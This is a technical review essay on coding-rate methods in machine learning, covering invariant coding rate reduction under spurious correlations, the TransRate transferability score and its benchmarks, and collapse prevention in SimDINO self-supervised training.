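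The shift in the theorem is also extreme. At δ = 0.01, mismatched inputs become 99 times as common, and this factor grows without limit as the environmental encoder approaches the maximum. Zhou and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier's error changes by at most ρ if the classes keep their proportions and the distribution of features within each class changes by at most ρ in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any set of feature vectors). In the example, this distance is 0.98, which equals the change in error from 1% to 99%. A guarantee is therefore still possible if the size of the shift is also limited.

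The theorem also does not show that training would find the environmental encoder. The paper's simulations, which draw 200,000 examples per environment, agree closely with the formulas, but they evaluate the two prescribed encoders without training any. Under the model, at the 5% mismatch of Waterbirds, encoding the bird should score higher than encoding only the background, which loses about a quarter of the maximum score at ε² = 0.5. With four dimensions, an encoder could give each combination of bird and background its own direction, which scores 0.731 bits, against 0.527 for the background alone. The poor Waterbirds result may therefore reflect incomplete training, or a network that memorised the 240 exceptions, more than a bias towards the background built into the objective.

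### Requiring one optimum in every environment

A common remedy for shortcuts is to train on several environments and look for what stays the same. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) seeks features for which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in error between environments. Whether such methods work depends on how the environments differ. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, notes that IRM needs shortcuts to vary in strength between environments while the useful relationships stay constant.

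Zhou and colleagues tried to carry this idea over to MCR². Their version, invariant coding rate reduction (ICR²), adds a matrix called a coding operator that acts on the features. The operator must keep every feature at length 1 and give the highest possible rate reduction in each training environment separately. This requirement rules out an encoder if its features would need different operators in different environments.

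For the environmental encoder, an operator amounts to choosing two unit vectors to replace (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the angle θ between them matters, and the rate reduction is

½ log₂[(1 + a + (a²/4) sin²θ) / (1 + a + a²δ(1 − δ) sin²θ)].

With ε² = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the score is 0 bits when the vectors coincide, 0.231 bits at 45° and 0.402 bits at 90°. A right angle gives the highest score for every δ except ½, where the score is zero at all angles. Leaving the features unchanged is therefore optimal in every environment, including the reversed one. The environmental encoder always satisfies the requirement, however much its reliability varies, and its score can be arbitrarily close to the best possible under ICR².

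IRM's requirement on classifiers is stricter because it depends on the labels attached to each direction. If S is wrong 1% of the time in one environment and 2% in another, the correct odds for the same feature vector are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so no single classifier minimises the cross-entropy in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves for a similar two-feature model that any two distinct environments are enough for the invariance condition to exclude the environmental feature, although a practical form of IRM can still fail there. ICR² loses the information about labels because each environment's optimum depends only on the angle between the directions.

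*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that linear IRM can accept a predictor that uses only environmental features when there are no more training environments than dimensions of those features. For the nonlinear case, the paper constructs a predictor that has almost zero accuracy after the correlations reverse.

Other constraints on coding rates may do better than ICR². *Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* represents each class as a subspace and trains these subspaces to align across environments, while a rate term keeps them from collapsing. It reports results competitive with strong methods on DomainBed, a collection of tests with changed environments, and finds that both parts are necessary. Alignment would penalise the environmental encoder if the correlation were reversed in one training environment, because the main direction of each class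 would differ there. It would not help if S is usually right in all of them, because the main directions would already agree.

### Would cross-entropy do better?

On Waterbirds, the paper uses cross-entropy only to fit the linear classifier, not to train an encoder. The CIFAR-10 comparison with corrupted labels does not show how an encoder trained with cross-entropy would perform on Waterbirds, because random label errors give a network no simple alternative rule to learn, whereas the backgrounds in Waterbirds do.

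In the two-feature model, a near-optimal cross-entropy is no safer. When the environmental feature S is wrong 1% of the time, the best classifier using only S has an average loss of 0.081 bits, compared with 0 for the stable feature and 1 bit for guessing. This gap also shrinks to zero as the exceptions become rarer. Any score that averages over the training data and gives rare exceptions little weight has the same weakness.

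On labelled data from the new environment, a fixed classifier's cross-entropy rises from 0.081 to 6.58 bits after the reversal, while the rate reduction remains 0.402. Rate reduction does not include the classifier, so it cannot test a particular assignment of labels to directions.

Experiments confirm that networks trained with cross-entropy use shortcuts too, so such failures are not peculiar to MCR². On Colored MNIST, where the colour of a digit predicts its label in training and mostly the opposite label in the test, *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports accuracies of 16.1% for ordinary training and 66.9% for IRM, with chance at 50%. The closest comparison on Waterbirds is in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), where a ResNet-50 trained from random weights with cross-entropy had an accuracy of 6.9%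 on the worst of the four groups. The network and training settings differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so comparing their 10.9% with this 6.9% does not show which objective is better.

Low accuracy can mean that the features lack information about the bird, or that the classifier gives this information too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested which was the cause by keeping the features fixed and retraining only the last layer on images in which the background no longer predicted the label.

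| Cross-entropy network | Worst group, original classifier | Worst group, retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% |

The pretrained network had learned to recognise the birds, but its original classifier relied too heavily on the background. The network trained from random weights barely exceeded chance even after retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to the small training set. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% on the worst group without training its features on Waterbirds. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

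Zhou and colleagues fitted their linear classifier to the skewed training images, so their 10.9% could reflect either information missing from the features or information the classifier weighted badly. In the two-feature model, the environmental encoder discards the stable feature, so retraining the classifier on balanced data could not raise accuracy above 50%. Repeating the last-layer test on MCR² features, with cross-entropy features from the same network as a control, would show how closely the trained encoder resembles the environmental encoder.

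## Choosing a pretrained model with TransRate

On Waterbirds, a network pretrained on ImageNet did far better than one trained from random weights. The starting network matters on most small datasets, and public collections offer thousands of pretrained networks that differ in design and training data. The reliable way to choose is to fine-tune every candidate (continue its training on the new task) and compare the accuracies. A transferability score is meant to predict how the candidates would rank, using the features each one computes before fine-tuning. Some scores can also compare the layers of one network, for users who want to keep the early layers and train the later ones from scratch.

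Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, proposed scoring pretrained networks by the rate reduction with respect to the new task's labels, and called this score TransRate. MCR² trains a network to increase the rate reduction, whereas TransRate only measures it on pretrained networks. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took them about 8,400 seconds, while extracting its features took 30 seconds and computing TransRate took another 1.3. According to *ModelLens* (2026), even this is too slow for searching a whole public collection, because every candidate must still process the new dataset once.

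### Computing the score

The procedure for one model and one labelled dataset of m images has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network once, and collect the features at the chosen layer as the columns of Z.
2. Subtract the mean vector from every column.
3. Rescale the features so that their total variance is 1.
4. Compute the coding rate of all the features, and subtract the average coding rate of the classes, weighted by size.

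If the task is to predict a number instead of a class, Huang and colleagues sort the target values, divide them into ten ranges and treat each range as a class.

Their ε is the squared error allowed per coordinate, which corresponds to ε²/d in the coding-rate formula used so far. They set it to 0.0001. In the earlier formula, this means ε² = 0.051 per vector for the 512-dimensional features of a ResNet-18 and 0.205 for the 2,048-dimensional features of a ResNet-50. Their scores are in nats because they use natural logarithms.

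Comparing networks trained on different data or with different designs takes one more step. Huang and colleagues found the features of such networks too different to compare directly, so they multiply ZZᵀ and the corresponding matrix of each class by

(ZZᵀ)⁻¹UUᵀ,

where the columns of U are the class means. For the dataset as a whole, the factor (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ cancels ZZᵀ and leaves UUᵀ. The first term of the score is then the coding rate of the class means alone, which can occupy no more directions than there are classes. This is a substantial change to the rate reduction, although the paper presents it as an implementation detail.

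### The mutual-information argument

Huang and colleagues justify TransRate as an estimate of the mutual information between features and labels, h(Z) − h(Z|Y). They replace each differential entropy with the entropy of features rounded to a fine grid. The rounding adds the same amount to both terms, so the subtraction removes it. They then approximate the entropy of the rounded features with the rate-distortion function, and approximate that function with the coding rate.

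The last approximation can fail badly. Suppose two equally common classes lie in perpendicular planes of a four-dimensional space, with a total variance of 1 spread evenly. If the allowed distortion is 0.0001 per coordinate, all the features together have variance ¼ in each of four directions and a coding rate of 2 log₂ 2,501 = 22.6 bits. Each class has variance ½ in each of two directions and a rate of log₂ 5,001 = 12.3 bits. TransRate is the difference, 10.3 bits, but the mutual information between the features and a binary label is at most 1 bit.

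The error is in the first term, which includes bits for the empty space between the planes. An encoder could send 1 bit to identify the plane and 12.3 bits to locate the vector within it, for a total of 13.3 bits instead of 22.6.

The score can also be too low. In the earlier example of one class at u and the other at −u, TransRate is 0, although the mutual information is 1 bit. TransRate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The example also contradicts a statement by Huang and colleagues that no classifier can do better than guessing when TransRate computes the same covariance matrix for every class.

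Their main theoretical result bounds the average log-likelihood that the best classifier can assign to the correct labels while the features stay fixed. For equally common classes, it lies approximately between

TransRate − H(Y) − H(Z) and TransRate − H(Y),

where H(Z) is the entropy of the rounded features. The derivation assumes that TransRate equals the mutual information. With the computed values for the two planes, the bounds are −13.3 and 9.3 bits. A perfect classifier has a log-likelihood of 0 and random guessing has −1 bit, so the bounds exclude nothing of interest.

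Even an exact estimate of the mutual information between the features and the labels would be little help in choosing a model. Networks usually give different images different feature vectors, so if each image has one correct label, the features determine the label and the mutual information equals the entropy of the labels. On CIFAR-100, that is 6.64 bits for every such network. The networks differ in how easily a classifier can extract the label, which depends on how the features are arranged.

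TransRate does respond to arrangement, since rate reduction favours perpendicular classes, so it may still be useful for ranking. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter if all of them are far above 6.64 bits. Perpendicular, compact classes are plausibly a good starting point, but fine-tuning changes the features, and TransRate measures them only beforehand. Researchers also disagree about whether compact classes are desirable. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, a survey of these methods, describe a score called TMI that instead favours more variation within each class, and call the question unresolved. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether TransRate ranks models well.

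### The original tests

Huang and colleagues tested 32 pretrained models on 16 tasks. They tuned the settings for fine-tuning, averaged the models' accuracies over 20 runs, and compared them with the scores. Kendall's τ, a common measure of agreement, is the share of model pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Weighted τ gives more weight to pairs that include one of the best models.

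Two of the competing scores, H-score and LogME, also appear in most later tests. H-score, as given in *Newer is not always better* (Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2021), is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ_B, where Σ is the covariance of the features and Σ_B is their covariance after replacing each feature vector with the mean of its class. It is high when the class means differ a lot relative to the overall spread. LogME fits a linear model from features to labels and computes the probability of the observed labels averaged over all possible weights, rather than at the best weights.

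The table gives the mean weighted τ over all the target datasets in each of three experiments. In the first, the candidates are ResNet-18 networks trained on different source datasets. In the other two, they are networks of different designs, all trained on ImageNet.

| What differs between candidates | Candidates | Target datasets | TransRate | LogME | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 10 or 11 | 12 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
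| Architecture | up to 7 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Architecture | up to 13 | 8 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

TransRate was ahead in all three, though only modestly when the source dataset varied. In that experiment, H-score had the highest linear correlation with accuracy on eight of the twelve targets. Both kinds of comparison use the extra projection. For classes of equal size, this projection is the H-score's matrix Σ⁻¹Σ_B, up to a constant factor. The table is therefore stronger evidence for combining rate reduction with the H-score than for using rate reduction alone.

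In the layer experiments, which do not use the projection, Huang and colleagues kept the first K layers of a pretrained network, trained the rest from scratch and asked which K gave the best accuracy. TransRate ranked the options perfectly in 9 of 15 experiments, compared with 3 for the best competitor, but most experiments had only four options. A coding rate can also grow with dimension alone, and the number of features changes between layers. In the ResNet-20, for example, the three earlier candidates have 32 features and the three later ones have 64. They did not compare TransRate with a fixed rule such as always preferring later layers, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the arrangement of the classes.

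TransRate also did well on four networks trained on ImageNet without labels, and on four networks for predicting the properties of molecules. However, a random ordering of four networks has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct.

### Surgical video

*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, 2025) compares pretrained models for identifying the stage of an operation from video frames. The researchers tested 15 models on RAMIE, which contains recordings of chest surgery divided into 13 phases, and 12 of them on AutoLaparo, which contains recordings of hysterectomies divided into seven. They computed each score separately on subsets of the frames and combined the results by taking the mean, minimum or maximum. The table gives weighted τ for the mean.

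| Score | AutoLaparo | RAMIE |
|---|---|---|
| LogME | 0.833 | 0.835 |
| H-score | −0.203 | 0.365 |
| TransRate | −0.195 | −0.181 |

TransRate stayed between −0.18 and −0.21 however the subsets were combined, and Singh, Li and Al Khalil conclude that it consistently reverses the true order. The data are too weak to support this, because for random rankings ordinary Kendall's τ has a standard deviation of 0.22 with 12 models and 0.19 with 15, and the weighted version varies more. The two datasets also share most of their models, so they are not independent tests. It is safer to conclude that TransRate gave no useful information about which model to choose.

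LogME's high score depended on a few models. Removing the three best models from the RAMIE comparison lowered its weighted τ from 0.835 to 0.24, and also removing the three worst lowered it to −0.07. On AutoLaparo, removing only the best model lowered it from 0.825 (for the minimum) to 0.36. LogME could separate strong models from weak ones, but it could not do the harder task of ranking models of similar accuracy.

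### A benchmark that a fixed list can win

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the benchmark that most papers on transferability scores use. It consists of 11 ImageNet networks, mainly ResNets and DenseNets of several sizes, and a small set of image datasets. They ranked the networks once, based on size and alternating between the two main families, and used that ranking for every dataset without looking at the data. Its mean weighted τ over six datasets was 0.91, compared with 0.573 for LogME, 0.552 for H-score and 0.195 for TransRate.

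The fixed list wins because the largest ResNet is the best model on eight of the ten datasets for which the researchers show rankings. A score can therefore do well on this benchmark by ranking large networks highly, which a user could do from the networks' names alone. When the researchers kept only seven networks, one per family, every score fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

The same objection applies to the original architecture tests, which used four MobileNets of different widths and three ResNets of different depths. A fixed ranking by size might have done well there too, but Huang and colleagues did not include this baseline.

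TransRate's weighted τ is also much lower in the new benchmark than in the original paper on the same target datasets. The original figures below are from the test with up to 13 architectures, at least six of which are also in the benchmark.

| Target | TransRate, original | TransRate, benchmark | LogME, original | LogME, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
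| Aircraft | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Pets | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.41 |

LogME rises on one dataset and falls on two, as one might expect when the candidates change. TransRate falls by more than 0.5 on all three.

### How stable are such comparisons?

Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022), in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, constructed 715,000 experiments by varying the candidates, the target dataset and the measure of agreement. They did not test TransRate, but the best score varied with the task, so a single comparison is weak evidence that one score is better than another. LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of the experiments on choosing a source dataset for image segmentation (labelling every pixel). It was best in only 17% of those on choosing an architecture for image classification, where NLEEP, a score that first divides the features into Gaussian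 clusters, was best in 73%.

The researchers also measured how well two experiments that differ in only one component agree on the ranking of the scores, with 1 for full agreement and 0 for none. In the segmentation tests, agreement was 0.60 when the candidates changed, 0.53 when the measure changed, and 0.23 when the target dataset changed, so a score's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. The 715,000 experiments are also far from independent, because they reuse the same fine-tuned networks in different combinations and involve only 17 target datasets for segmentation and nine for classification.

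A more recent study, *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026), varied only the sample of target data. It compared seven scores, including LogME and H-score but not TransRate, on eight datasets. All the candidates were ResNet-18 networks trained on other medical datasets or on ImageNet. The researchers drew five random subsets of each size from each target dataset, keeping the class proportions constant.

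On 5% samples of a breast ultrasound dataset, about 27 images each, LogME ranked a network trained on blood cells first for some samples and last for others. H-score was the least stable score overall. Every score agreed poorly with the accuracies after fine-tuning, even when it was computed from all the training images.

The rankings used as the correct answer were also unstable. The blood-cell network ranked third, sixth or tenth on the same breast task, depending on the training sample used to fine-tune it. Another network ranked second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC, a measure less affected by unequal class sizes. The breast test set has only 156 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and can reorder several networks. Part of the low agreement therefore comes from noise in the accuracies, which no score could predict.

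Results were no better on three-dimensional scans. In *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 23 candidate models on 14 tasks. On four segmentation tasks, the mean Kendall's τ was −0.107 for LogME and −0.097 for H-score. On five tasks that assign one diagnosis or number to a patient, it was 0.055 for LogME and −0.025 for H-score. Their own method, InsightRank, reached 0.352 on those five tasks. For most pairs of models, it ranks the one whose features vary in more directions higher, a property of the spectrum that can be measured without labels. But Tang and colleagues developed the rule using the same tasks, and its top three choices did not include the best model on any of them.

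### Why the results disagree

The choice of candidate networks explains much of the variation between studies. A pool with a few very good or very bad networks is easy to rank, as LogME's results on surgical video show. The candidates' training data matters too. In *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025), the ETran score had a mean weighted τ of 0.562 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.143 for networks trained on CIFAR-100. But differences between pools affect all scores and do not explain why TransRate did so much worse than LogME on the same surgical models.

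TransRate is particularly sensitive to the number of images per class relative to the number of features. The small-sample bias lowers the coding rate of a class more than that of the whole dataset, which raises the score, and the effect grows with dimension. For example, CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, with 500 in each class. If their features were random, equally spread in all directions and unrelated to the labels, with a total variance of 1 and no projection, TransRate would be about 235 bits for 512-dimensional features and about 1,540 bits for 2,048-dimensional ones. The difference of about 1,300 bits would be unrelated to the classes. Differences in the plain score between networks of different designs may thus mainly reflect the number of features.

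This bias mattered much less in the original test of source datasets, where every candidate was a ResNet-18 with the same number of features. When Huang and colleagues reduced the number of images per class in that test from 6,000 to 50, TransRate's rankings became only slightly worse. But the surgical models include ResNets and several kinds of transformer, with different numbers of features. Video makes the shortage of data worse, because frames taken one second apart look similar and add less variation than the same number of separate photographs.

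H-score has a similar weakness. On artificial data with 1,000 features, the H-score of a small sample was about 75 times its value for a million examples. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected this by moving the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance towards their average, by an amount calculated from the sample. The correction raised the correlation with accuracy by as much as 0.8. The coding rate also adds a constant to every eigenvalue, but TransRate fixes that constant at 0.0001 however few images there are. To compare networks, Ibrahim and colleagues also project all features at random to the same lower dimension. Doing the same for TransRate would remove the advantage it gives to larger feature vectors, but not the bias from small classes.

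Feature scale can have an equally large effect. The paper describes rescaling the features, but the program in its appendix does not rescale them. When all the nonzero variances are large compared with 0.0001, doubling the length of every vector adds 1 bit per direction in use to each term of the score. With 2,048 features and 500 images per class, the first term grows by 2,048 bits and the second by at most 500, so the score rises by at least 1,548 bits even though the arrangement of the classes hasn't changed.

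The instruction for rescaling is ambiguous. According to the text, the trace of the covariance matrix should be 1, but the formula divides the features by the square root of the trace of ZZᵀ, which is the trace of the covariance matrix times the number of images, m. If we follow the formula literally with 50,000 images, the total variance is 1/50,000 and the allowed error per coordinate is five times that. The score for the two perpendicular planes then falls from 10.3 bits to 0.003. The score also depends on the number of images, because adding images shrinks every feature while the allowed error stays fixed.

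The program also omits the projection and gives every class the same weight, whereas the formula weights classes by size. If one phase of an operation has 90% of the frames and a coding rate of 10 bits, and another has 10% of the frames and a rate of 2 bits, the formula subtracts 9.2 bits and the program subtracts 6. Equal weights also remove the guarantee that the score is never negative.

At least three scores could therefore be called TransRate: the plain formula, the formula with the projection, and the program. The surgical study does not specify its scaling or projection. If it used the program as printed, its negative result applies to a score that depends on feature length and dimension, not the one that did well in 2022. This would also fit the large drop on CIFAR-100, Aircraft and Pets, but none of these studies compares the versions on the same models. Such a comparison would need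 no further fine-tuning, since the accuracies already exist, and it could include the shuffled-label check for small-sample bias.

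## Preventing collapse in SimDINO

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels, so the training signal must come from the data. A common method takes several crops of one photograph, called views, and trains the network to give them all the same features. Two crops of a dog have different pixels but both show the dog, so this training should favour features that describe the dog.

A network that maps every photograph to the same vector matches all views perfectly, but its features are useless. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that such a collapsed network has an agreement loss of zero, the lowest value possible. Self-supervised methods therefore also need something that keeps the features of different photographs apart. *Simplifying DINO via Coding Rate Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the coding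 rate for this. The earlier experiments with rate reduction treated the altered copies of each photograph as a class, but this method needs only the coding rate of the whole batch.

### How DINO avoids collapse

DINO, the method that SimDINO simplifies, trains two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The student receives two large crops and ten small crops of each image, the teacher receives only the large ones, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and early in training each step combines 99.6% of the teacher's old weights with 0.4% of the student's.

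DINO adds an extra layer, the head, that turns each network's 256 output features into 65,536 scores. It subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which is called centring. It then divides both networks' scores by a temperature and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities.

Centring and a low temperature prevent opposite kinds of collapse. Without centring, both networks could assign all the probability to the same output for every image, giving a cross-entropy of zero. Centring cancels any scores that are the same for all images, which makes the probabilities equal. If both networks give 65,536 equal probabilities, their outputs are identical, but the cross-entropy is still log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits because it includes the entropy of the target. A low temperature works against equal probabilities by magnifying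 small differences between scores. Scores of 0.1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32 at a temperature of 1, but 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07 at 0.04.

Training can still end in collapse, since each step holds the teacher fixed, and a student matches a teacher that outputs equal probabilities best by doing the same. Wu and colleagues changed DINO's teacher update speed, last-layer normalisation and teacher temperature schedule one at a time, and training diverged early each time. They call the changes moderate, but the first cut the period over which the teacher averages the student's weights from roughly 250 steps to 10.

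DINO's successor, DINOv2, also trains the student to predict the features of hidden image patches. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), DINOv2 replaces simple centring with a procedure that balances the scores across the batch, and adds a term, KoLeo, that spreads the features out. Its largest model has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images.

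### Replacing the head with a coding rate

SimDINO keeps the student, the teacher and the crops, but removes the head, the centring and the softmax. It compares the 256 features directly, after scaling them to length 1, and minimises

L = E[½‖z_s − z_t‖²] − γR(Z_s).

Here z_s is the student's feature vector for one crop, and z_t is the teacher's for a large crop of the same photograph. R(Z_s) is the coding rate of the student's features across the batch, in nats, and γ sets its weight. For vectors of length 1, the first term is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. SimDINOv2 adds the same squared distance for hidden patches and drops KoLeo.

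The loss penalises collapse because a collapsed batch has a very low coding rate. At ε² = 0.5, 256-dimensional features spread evenly in all directions have a rate of 202.9 bits, or 140.6 nats. If every feature vector is identical, the rate is still 4.5 bits, or 3.1 nats, because the published algorithm does not subtract the mean. Collapse therefore makes the second term 137.5γ higher than it is for evenly spread features. The first term would average only 1 even if two views of a photograph had unrelated features, so collapse cannot be the optimum once γ exceeds 1/137.5, or 0.0073. Features can also, in principle, match between views of the same photograph and still be spread out across different photographs.

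How strongly the rate term resists collapse depends on how far it has gone. If the features have standard deviation s along some direction, the rate in nats increases with s at

s/(s² + ε²/d).

This slope peaks at 11.3, when s equals ε/√d, the standard deviation of the noise in the coding-rate formula (0.044 here). The slope is 0.5 at s = 0.001 and zero at s = 0, so the rate term could not separate features that were exactly equal. But a randomly initialised network starts with some differences between features, and these grow exponentially at first because the slope is proportional to s when s is near zero.

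### Setting the weight

If γ is too small, collapse can still pay. If it is too large, the spread of the features matters more than agreement. Wu and colleagues choose γ so that the two terms have gradients of similar size. They bound the gradient of the rate for n feature vectors by a multiple of √(d·min(d, n)/n)/ε, treat the gradient of the distance term as constant in size, and conclude that γ should be proportional to

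ε√(n/(d·min(d, n))).

With a constant of 1, n = 512, d = 256 and ε² = 0.5, the rule gives γ = 0.0625, well above the 0.0073 at which collapse is ruled out. Wu and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic and still tune the constant.

The rule's scaling of γ with batch size is doubtful. The distance term is an average over n photographs, so its gradient with respect to the full feature matrix shrinks as 1/√n. The paper's bound on the rate term's gradient also shrinks as 1/√n once n exceeds d. Balancing the two would then make γ independent of n, but the rule doubles γ when the batch size quadruples.

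### Results on ImageNet and segmentation

Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers without labels for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then froze the features and classified new photographs with a linear probe and, separately, by the labels of the nearest training photographs (k-NN). ViT-B is a medium-sized transformer and ViT-L is a larger one.

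| Method | Network | k-NN accuracy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ViT-B | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| SimDINO | ViT-B | 74.9% | 77.3% |
| DINO | ViT-L | diverged | diverged |
| SimDINO | ViT-L | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B | 76.0% | 77.2% |
| SimDINOv2 | ViT-B | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L | 80.8% | 82.0% |
| SimDINOv2 | ViT-L | 81.1% | 82.4% |

The simpler versions score higher in every pair, but by only 0.3 to 0.4 points for the larger DINOv2 network, and the table gives one figure per setting without the variation between runs. The failed DINO run used the ViT-B settings unchanged, so it shows that DINO needs retuning for a new network, while SimDINO worked without it. SimDINOv2 also differed from DINOv2 in more than the loss. It used a teacher that updated faster, initially keeping 90% of its weights at each step instead of 99.2%, and a different initial scaling of the network's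 layers.

Results on dividing photographs into objects and regions vary more. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a method that finds objects without labels had an average precision of 2.5 with SimDINO features and 1.8 with DINO features. On ADE20K, where a linear layer labels every pixel, SimDINO scored 33.7 and DINO 33.1 in mean overlap with the correct regions. With ViT-B, SimDINOv2 scored 36.9 and DINOv2 32.5, but with ViT-L the gap was only 41.8 to 41.0. The DINOv2 run with ViT-B scored below plain DINO, so part of the larger gap may come from a weak baseline.

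The strongest evidence for SimDINO concerns its stability. Wu and colleagues trained both SimDINO and DINO on COCO, which is about a tenth the size of ImageNet, and SimDINO reached much higher k-NN accuracy on ImageNet. With a small transformer, ViT-S, SimDINO's k-NN accuracy was 68.3% at a batch size of 256, 69.7% at 512 and 69.6% at 1,024.

Copying the student's weights into the teacher at every step removes the slow teacher. With this change, DINO collapsed, but SimDINO reached 58.6% k-NN accuracy and 68.0% with a linear probe, so the rate term can prevent collapse without the slow teacher. With the slow teacher, the same network reached 69.7% and 73.6%, so the slow teacher also improves the features in some way other than preventing collapse.

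### An independent rerun

In *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*, Zaher, Moummad and colleagues (2026) trained DINO and SimDINO with the official SimDINO code, again using ViT-B and 100 epochs. They compared both with their own method, BITS, in which the student predicts a 256-bit code computed by the teacher. BITS also applies the coding rate to the student's scores for the 256 bits. One version of BITS keeps the layer that produces the code, and the other resets it to random weights every ten epochs.

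The table includes mean average precision and effective rank. Mean average precision is high when a search with one photograph ranks others of its class first. Effective rank is a soft count of the directions that the features use, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the spectrum after scaling it to sum to 1. The last column gives linear-probe accuracy on iNat2019, a dataset of photographs of plant and animal species, with the features frozen.

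| Method | k-NN | Linear probe | Retrieval precision | Effective rank | iNat2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 72.4% | 76.3% | 35.7 | 400 | 36.6% |
| SimDINO | 69.5% | 75.3% | 38.6 | 324 | 36.2% |
| BITS, fixed layer | 73.3% | 76.7% | 43.4 | 404 | 53.2% |
| BITS, reset layer | 73.5% | 77.8% | 50.6 | 480 | 29.7% |

In the rerun, DINO did better than SimDINO in classification, reversing the original result. SimDINO was still better at retrieval and at finding objects without labels, with an average precision of 2.2 against 1.8. SimDINO's accuracy fell 5.4 points from the original, while DINO's fell only half a point. Batch size may explain part of SimDINO's drop, because the rerun used batches of 256 instead of 512, and the same change lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points in the original test with ViT-S. Whether SimDINO has better k-NN accuracy therefore depends on the training setup,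 at least for ViT-B.

Other groups have adopted the method without testing it against DINO on the same data. *M3Ret* (2025) uses the SimDINO loss to train a model for searching medical images, including three-dimensional scans and video. Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained SimDINOv2 from scratch on 1.1 million plant photographs. With one labelled example per species, their ViT-L identified 77.4% of plants in a 25-species test, compared with 35.6% for SimDINOv2 trained on ImageNet. Both models use the rate term, so the gain comes from the training data. The result shows that SimDINOv2 can be trained on a different collection of about ImageNet's size, though this is less than a hundredth of the number of images used to train the largest DINOv2 model.

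### Other penalties against collapse

VICReg, an earlier method, penalises the covariance matrix directly. In a version written out in *Latent World Modeling for Point-Cloud Video Pretraining* (2026), the penalty is

(1/d) Σ max(0, 1 − σᵣ) + (0.04/d) Σ Cᵣₛ² over r ≠ s,

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of coordinate r and Cᵣₛ is the covariance of two coordinates. The first part raises any standard deviation below 1, with the same slope however small it is, so unlike the coding rate it does not weaken close to collapse. It acts on coordinates, though, so it misses the zero eigenvalue of two coordinates that are always equal. The second part has to detect this. When every coordinate has variance 1, the sum of squared covariances equals Σ(λᵢ − 1)².

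An empty direction adds only 1 to that sum, while a direction with variance 10 adds 81. Moving a little variance into an empty direction lowers the sum ten times as fast when it comes from the direction with variance 10 as when it comes from one with variance 1. For the coding rate, with features rescaled to length 1 and ε² = 0.5, the corresponding ratio is only 1.4. VICReg therefore mainly shrinks dominant directions, whereas the coding rate mainly fills weak ones.

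Neither penalty guarantees that collapse will be prevented. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out that a positive weight on VICReg's variance penalty does not by itself exclude collapse, because some varied representation must also have a lower total loss than the collapsed one. The threshold of 0.0073 for γ came from the same condition. *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin* (2026) cites a theoretical result that VICReg does not in general recover full-rank features.

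KoLeo, the regularization term in DINOv2, estimates differential entropy from the average logarithm of the distance between each feature vector and its nearest neighbour in the batch. It strongly separates near-duplicates but hardly responds when the features leave some directions unused. For 512 random unit vectors in 256 dimensions, the typical nearest-neighbour distance is about 1.27. Restricting the vectors to a 128-dimensional subspace reduces this distance to about 1.21, which changes its logarithm by only 0.05. The same restriction reduces the coding rate at ε² = 0.5 from 202.9 to 148.6 bits, ignoring small-sample bias.

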